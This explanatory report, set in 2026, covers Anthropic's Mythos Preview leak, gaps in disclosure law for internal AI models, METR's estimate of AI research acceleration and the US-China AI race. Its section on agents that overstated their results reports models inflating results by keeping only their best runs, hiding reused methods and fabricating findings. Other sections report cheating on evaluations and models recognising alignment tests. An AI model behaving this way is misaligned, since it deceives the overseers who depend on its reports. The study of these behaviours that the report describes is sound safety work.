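Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, on 24 February 2026. The public first heard of it 30 days later, through a leak, and Anthropic announced it 12 days after that. California and the EU have rules relevant to such models, but neither clearly requires a company to tell the public about a model that only its own staff use. Secrecy is only part of the reason outsiders are unaware of progress, because many people have also missed progress that companies announced openly.

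### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in its training, Mythos Preview already looked like a large advance. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic was worried that the model might damage the company's internal systems, so it spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. This was the first time Anthropic had done such a check before wide internal use.

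*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about the model. After Fortune (2026) found the draft, a spokesperson confirmed that the model was "a step change" and that early-access customers were already trying it. Government organisations also tested the model before Anthropic published the system card, so some officials knew about it before the announcement, and possibly before the leak.

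| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak | Staff and some early-access customers |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | Staff and more than 40 outside organisations |
| By 12 June | Anthropic has released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The public can use Fable 5, the more restricted version |

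Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Neither the company's Responsible Scaling Policy nor any regulator required it to restrict the release.

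Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but from 7 April outsiders could read more about it than about many models they could use, although they could not check the results themselves. Before then, the model's existence was secret. Anthropic's February risk report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, even though staff started using Mythos Preview that month. Anthropic's policy extends these reports to internal models only when the company judges that they pose significant extra risk.

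### How far ahead internal models are

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney in AI Frontiers, argued that the most capable AI systems were increasingly out of public view. At the time, companies kept every major model in-house for months before release. They used some of this time for testing, which Acharya and Delaney welcomed. But the two expected the gap to widen, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell it to competitors.

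The known cases since then do not show a steadily widening gap. The table includes figures from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a follow-up guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), and from *Under the Radar*, a 2026 policy paper by the America First Policy Institute.

| Model | Length of gap | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 6 months | Internal use before release |
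| o3 (2024–2025) | 4 months | Announcement to release |
| GPT-5 (2025) | at least 3 weeks | Outside testing before release |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | 6 weeks | Internal use before announcement |
| Leading companies' undisclosed models (early 2026) | about 2 months | Estimated lead over the best public models |

These figures are not directly comparable. People knew about o3 for four months before they could use it, but they did not know about Mythos Preview for the first 30 days. The figure for GPT-5 is how long METR had access to the model, and OpenAI's staff may have used it for longer. The America First Policy Institute, which wants the government to see undisclosed models, does not give a source for its two-month estimate.

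Time is also an imperfect measure of how much outsiders are missing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models since November 2023, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model two months ahead of the public frontier would perform about 19 percent better than the best public model, and one six months ahead would perform 68 percent better. Progress would have to be more than four times as fast for outsiders to miss as much in six weeks as they would in six months at that rate. But Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than Anthropic's earlier trend predicted, so during its six weeks inside the company, outsiders missed more than six weeks of ordinary progress.

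### What the law requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on any new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by the time it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing a report. Anthropic had customers testing Mythos Preview at least 12 days before it published the system card, but if they were mainly evaluating the model, no report was due.

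Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so voters can't see them.

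A quarterly schedule is slow compared with the pace of releases. Suppose a company sends a summary every 91 days and starts using a new model on a random day. If it keeps the model secret for 42 days, as Anthropic nearly did, the chance that a summary falls due in that time is 42/91, or 46 percent, so more often than not the state would learn about the model no earlier than everyone else.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains these estimates, so regulators could have some warning of a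 dangerous model before it exists.

The code's detailed report on a particular model comes later, but signatories must submit it before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models. But a company that never sells a model may never have to submit the report. Delaney and colleagues think the EU's rules arguably cover internal use, though less clearly than California's.

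*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. They don't know what to ask for because they can't independently find out which internal systems exist, and they would need more oversight to find out. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and competitors examine it whether or not the company cooperates, but outsiders can't do this for an internal model. SB 53 requires companies to review their precautions before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define "extensively", so the requirement is looser than it seems. Kwon and Casper contrast AI oversight with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

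The US federal government relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but they are not required to.

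Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning that users could get around their safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. According to the America First Policy Institute, some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June, and the controls did not apply to it. Foreign employees whom the order had barred from using Mythos 5 could therefore have used a better model that the government knew little about.

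One remedy is to require developers to report on a model once it reaches a certain capability level, whether or not they plan to release it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would publish general summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Giving outsiders access can also help the company. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

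### Transparency scores and surveys

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In spring 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that the score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. It also quoted Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that "the most capable models are now the least transparent".

Some of the fall may be because the newer edition of the index added questions and scored several companies for the first time. The score is also a poor guide to whether the public knows what AI can do, because much of it concerns how companies build their models. The Mythos Preview system card, for example, contains hundreds of pages of test results but describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of internet text, other datasets and material generated by AI.

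Surveys often find a large gap between experts and the public, but most of them measure optimism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 73 percent of AI experts, but only 23 percent of American adults, thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. These answers do not show that the public knows less. Someone who understands AI well may expect to lose a job to it, and experts may be hopeful partly because AI has been good for their careers.

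Questions about the pace of progress come closer to testing what people know. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to predict specific milestones. On questions about AI's capabilities, the public's predictions matched the experts' only 9 percent of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. For 2030, the median expert forecast of AI accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 25 percentage points higher than the public's.

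A forecast of slower progress isn't necessarily wrong, and the public sometimes predicted faster progress than the experts did. For example, the public gave a higher probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Some respondents may not have known how hard these problems were, but experts' forecasts can be wrong too, so disagreeing with them doesn't prove ignorance.

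Company secrecy probably explains little of this gap. Most academic experts cannot use unreleased models either, so their extra knowledge is mainly information that anyone could find. The gap between companies and everyone else could be much larger, but these surveys do not measure it.

They also don't measure what people know about existing systems. In 2025, 47 percent of American adults said they had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022. In a survey of 30 countries, more than half of respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is. These answers don't show whether people are right about what AI can do. A better survey would test people on whether AI can already do specific things, such as find unknown flaws in a web browser.

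### Did progress become invisible?

Even public progress can be hard to see. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in January 2025 that AI was improving fastest at specialist work that most people never do. In mid-2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions in one test, and by late 2024 OpenAI's models beat human experts on it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the top score rose from 4.4 to about 72 percent in a year. Meanwhile, chatbots still made obvious mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

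Lovely's main example was o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 with record scores on several difficult tests. Many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks, and around the same time some ran headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would stop paying attention because they could not see the improvement for themselves, and would then be unprepared for what came next.

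Events in 2026 contradict the part of this argument about policymakers. Finding flaws in operating systems is specialist work, yet Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Proofs of famous mathematical problems also made specialist progress public, though few people could follow them. Lovely had allowed for something like this when he mentioned a common view that Washington would act only after a "warning shot", which could be a convincing but harmless demonstration of a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview was close to that, although the government's first response was a voluntary scheme.

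The part about ordinary users has held up better. A later column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series, written after the attack on Hugging Face, describes a typical manager who uses AI for searching and writing emails and does not understand the alarm, though this is a journalist's sketch and not survey data. The same column reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, with a warning that AI could end humanity, drew 142 million views on X. People were paying attention to AI by then, but many relied on what insiders told them and could not check it against their own experience.

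### Racing, security and inattention

Outsiders can be uninformed because of racing, security restrictions or their own inattention, and each cause calls for a different remedy. A disclosure law will not help much if the public overlooks results that are already published, and wider access could do harm if the restricted model can break into computers. Only secrecy caused by competition is evidence that racing hides progress.

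Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mostly for security reasons. The model's hacking ability was a good reason to limit who could use it, and Anthropic gave up sales by doing so. Acharya and Delaney had proposed using the time before a release in this way, as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders could prepare. However, the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day it was announced.

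Security is a weaker explanation for the six weeks before the announcement. A company can reveal that a model exists without giving anyone access to it, as Anthropic did in April. Competition may have been a reason for waiting, since rivals can learn what is possible from early news of a model. But ordinary launch preparations would also explain the delay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic described the leaked texts as early drafts it was considering for publication, so it was apparently already thinking about how to tell the public.

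There is better evidence that rivalry between countries reduced what the US government could learn. An earlier draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order could make the country less competitive, and that the final version allowed only 30 days. A 30-day review of Mythos Preview ending at its announcement would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic staff began using the model. A 90-day review would have started on 7 January, before the model was ready for internal use, so Anthropic would have had to show the government an unfinished version or delay the announcement.

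Competition can also lead companies to release models quickly, because each wants to win customers before its rivals do. This may be why GPT-5 and other recent models seem to have spent less time inside their companies than GPT-4 did. Outsiders then learn about new capabilities sooner, though developers have less time to test them.

This could change as AI gets better at AI research. A company has a reason to release a model when it expects the sales to be worth more than the research advantage it gives up by letting rivals use it. So far, the sales have usually been worth more. Fable 5 may be an early sign of a shift, because Anthropic made it less capable than Mythos 5 at AI research, as well as at hacking and biology. This resembles Acharya and Delaney's prediction, since the public got a model less useful for building competitors to Anthropic's own. But a company worried about AI systems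 speeding up their own development would have a safety reason to do the same, and the restriction alone does not show which reason mattered more.

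## How well developers and forecasters measure the pace

In early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools were making them faster when the tools were slowing them down. By late 2026, the larger error seemed to be underestimating the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised many forecasters and some of METR's own staff. Competition limits how well outsiders can check this estimate, though it did not cause the programmers' earlier mistake.

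### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR's 2025 trial involved 16 programmers and 246 tasks, all in established open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies the percentages in the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

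| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent, but even 2 percent would contradict what the programmers believed. They were not racing anyone, so competition does not explain their error. They probably went wrong because someone who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. The result applies to a narrow group of programmers who knew their projects very well and used tools that are now far out of date.

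### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

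One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that take 10 hours each with or without AI. AI saves 18 of the 110 hours, or 16 percent. If the programmer leaves the first task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. This kind of trial therefore gets less accurate as AI gets more useful.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median answers for how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial,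 reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Anthropic used staff surveys to judge its acceleration. Its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and its report on Mythos Preview used a Slack poll of 130. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough.

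### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Better evidence, though only about Anthropic, came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test results for three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

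METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

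The confidence interval leaves out several sources of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

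METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders therefore lacked the data that best showed the acceleration.

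METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very unsure of this number. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. The 2025 trial is another reason for doubt, since its programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). But if Anthropic's staff overestimated by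 the same factor, they would still be about eight times as productive.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has two main steps:

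1. **Better methods are only part of progress.** Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power, and the growth of computing power has not sped up. If methods and computing power used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. **Researchers are only part of what produces better methods.** They also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are equally important, so that progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods 2.5 times as fast then takes 2.5², or about 6, times as much labour.

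Cotra allows for two to three times in the first step, which gives four to nine times as much labour. The final estimate is about ten, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements and each new one takes more work.

This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement depends on the square root. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would need only 3.7 times the labour, and if it were 0.3, 21 times. The calculation is therefore a good reason to think that researchers have sped up more than the company as a whole, but weak support for any particular number.

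In August, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR later found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

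### Agents that overstated their results

A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports a test of whether AI could do a complete research project alone. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

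By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower. After adjusting for this and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Sol also seemed to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated almost identical training runs and selected the good ones, although their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate their scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 53 on average, which looks like an improvement. Fable 5's report mentioned the extra runs only briefly, and Sol's omitted them.

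Tests of newer models did not settle the question, because the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method from memory, without disclosing this, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and contributed little fully independently, and an assistant can save researchers a lot of time even if it cannot invent a good method alone. Agents already make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Epoch AI's test also required them to find a promising idea and judge honestly whether it worked. The test covered only one invention, so models might do better or worse on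 others.

Inflated reports from agents could cause a developer to lose track of its own progress. A company that gives more research to agents will receive more of these reports, and if it is in a hurry, it may not want to take the time to check them. OpenAI has acknowledged that Sol sometimes fabricated research results, but there is no public evidence that a false report from an agent has misled a company about its overall pace.

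### When tests fall behind

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that when METR tested Sol before its release, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if Sol's attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements reliable.

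The tests were also becoming too easy. In January 2026, METR introduced a new set of tasks (METR, 2026). The new tasks raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which implies growth of about 17-fold a year rather than 10-fold. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip) reports that by spring the best model's time horizon was 12 hours, close to the longest the new tasks could measure. Longer tasks cost more to build and check, so keeping up with exponential growth becomes steadily more expensive.

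Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this problem into a mathematical model. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale. Tests can miss a capability but cannot detect one that the AI system lacks, so the highest level detected is a lower limit on the true one. If a system has reached level *y*, the probability that tests have detected it passing a threshold *y*\* is

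1 − exp(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)),

where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests, assumed here to be the same at every level. With *r* = 0.5, a system 2 points past the threshold has a 63 percent chance of detection, and on average it gets 2 points past before anyone notices. If a developer invests half as much sensitivity in its tests (*r* = 0.25), the chance falls to 39 percent and the average overshoot doubles to 4 points. If there are no tests at all above a certain level, further progress never raises the chance of detection.

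Bova and colleagues attribute late detection mainly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. Competition can prevent developers from building good tests or acting on the results. The formula shows what happens if competition reduces *r*, but not whether competition does reduce it. The shorter testing schedules of 2025 suggest that it might, although automation and more frequent releases also contributed to them.

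Faster progress also makes tests outdated sooner. In a simpler example, a developer renews its tests at regular intervals, and each new set can measure up to 8 points beyond the best model at the time. If capability rises by 2 points a month, the model reaches the maximum score after four months. If the developer renews the tests every six months, they can't measure the model's progress during the last two. The final column of the table gives the average delay in detecting that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, assuming that it is equally likely to cross at any time and that the tests detect the crossing immediately unless the model is already at the maximum score.

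| Progress per month | Tests renewed every | Time at maximum score | Progress hidden by the end | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 months | 2 months | 4 points | 10 days |
| 4 points | 6 months | 4 months | 16 points | 40 days |
| 2 points | 12 months | 8 months | 16 points | 80 days |
| 4 points | 12 months | 10 months | 40 points | 125 days |

If a developer renews its tests every six months, doubling the pace quadruples both the hidden progress and the delay. Renewing the tests every three months would bring the hidden progress back to 4 points but require building twice as many sets. A company whose research suddenly speeds up can therefore become much less aware of its own progress even if it doesn't cut its testing budget.

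New tests may not help if models recognise them. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test's environment looked fake. Such a model could behave well when it thinks someone is checking its alignment, or hide an ability. The study measured whether models could tell the tests apart, which is necessary for such behaviour but does not prove it.

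### How forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, changed the direction of its forecasts twice in 19 months. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research and passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026, the group expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* Kokotajlo said the group's own dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, so its forecasts moved less than this comparison suggests.

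In November 2026, after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also revised his forecast after the report, and saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz is less confident than the AI Futures Project, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

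Forecasters have erred in both directions. Experts overestimated how much AI would help programmers in early 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, underestimated the later acceleration, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In January, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, about three months after METR thinks Anthropic's progress sped up. Its dates for superintelligence can't yet be judged too early or too late, since a revised forecast shows only that the forecaster has changed their mind.

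The November revisions are also not independent of each other, because the AI Futures Project and Christiano were both responding to METR's estimate for a single company. A date based on that estimate is only as certain as the estimate itself. For example, a milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away if the pace has doubled, but about three years away at 1.3 times the old pace and 16 months away at 3 times.

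Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been open about how fast they were moving. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in public data, on three of four measures, though it attributed this to models trained to reason rather than to AI doing research.

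This criticism is only partly fair. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate its progress, so forecasters were right to give more weight to an outside group with access to internal data. But Mowshowitz warns that some people have now overreacted and should also be ready for 2029 to arrive with life still mostly normal.

### Whether racing is to blame

Most of these errors would probably have happened without a race. The programmers in METR's trial had no competitors, and they refused to work without AI because it was useful. A company with no rivals would still find harder tests expensive to build, and its models could still cheat on them or recognise them as tests.

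Racing has a clearer effect on outsiders. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons depend on Anthropic having rivals. The second is a real information hazard, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

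The evidence that racing leaves developers themselves unaware of progress is weaker. Competition may lead them to build fewer tests or check their agents less carefully, and it gives them a reason to progress faster than their tests can track. But Anthropic gave METR a great deal of data and staff time during the race, and researchers on both sides were still unsure how to interpret the results. More openness would let others check the estimate but might not make it precise. An imprecise estimate would be a problem for any speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better ones, because no one could tell from an estimate of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times whether a company had kept to the limit.

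## The United States and China

American supporters of a race to superintelligence argue that the first country to build it could dominate the others, and that a large lead would leave time to make the technology safe. In late 2026, estimates put the best Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American models on sale. China's aims are harder to establish, but its government seems more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in reaching superintelligence first. It has, however, begun to discuss superintelligence as a danger.

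### The case for racing

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race towards it in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. For example, it might find an enemy's missile submarines or design a defence that stops every missile, so that the enemy could no longer deter an attack. If an authoritarian state built it first, that state's rule might become permanent.

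Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead gives a country time for safety work. A country one or two years ahead could pause for some months to work on alignment and still be in front, which a lead of one or two months would not allow. He concluded that the United States should move fast early so that it can be careful later, and use its strength to set up an international safety regime. The 2013 race model gives this argument some support, because in it a leader that can see its rival's progress chooses a level of safety in proportion to its lead.

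Politicians in both American parties use the first half of this argument. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race but give an example in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, racing halves the risk. But if an agreement or better intelligence on China lowered the 20 percent estimate to below 10 percent, holding back would be safer,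 so the choice depends on what the United States knows about China.

### What the same assumptions imply

Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' two main assumptions: superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous. A Chinese government that believed them would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished. The United States could escape this danger only if one of three things were true:

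- **China does not realise what superintelligence would mean.** But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- **The United States can keep its project secret.** This is unlikely, given the buildings, electricity and researchers it would need.
- **China thinks it can win.** But then the race is so close that nobody has a lead to spend on safety.

They see two further dangers. An AI system can overpower other great powers only if it improves faster than they can respond, and that speed would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control. If the engineers managed to control the system anyway, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

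Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they are less sure that it would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over research that looks harmless. This ignorance would help keep the peace, but it would also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control.

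Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two figures, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States should hold back too when

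10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That low threshold comes from assuming that a race is almost as bad as losing one. Someone who trusts American engineers to keep control might value a race between both countries at 5 and an unopposed American win at 9. The threshold then rises to 83 percent, and the United States would need very good inspections to be that confident.

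### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, deny that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. They argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge spreads. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Companies also copy each other through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up therefore speeds up its rivals too.

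Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and explain that these leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Advanced AI requires the chips those machines print, so part of the American lead may last longer than a lead in methods alone would.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. It could sabotage China's programme, bomb it, share the technology, or enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. A government that is unwilling to attack and has no agreement to offer would eventually lose its lead.

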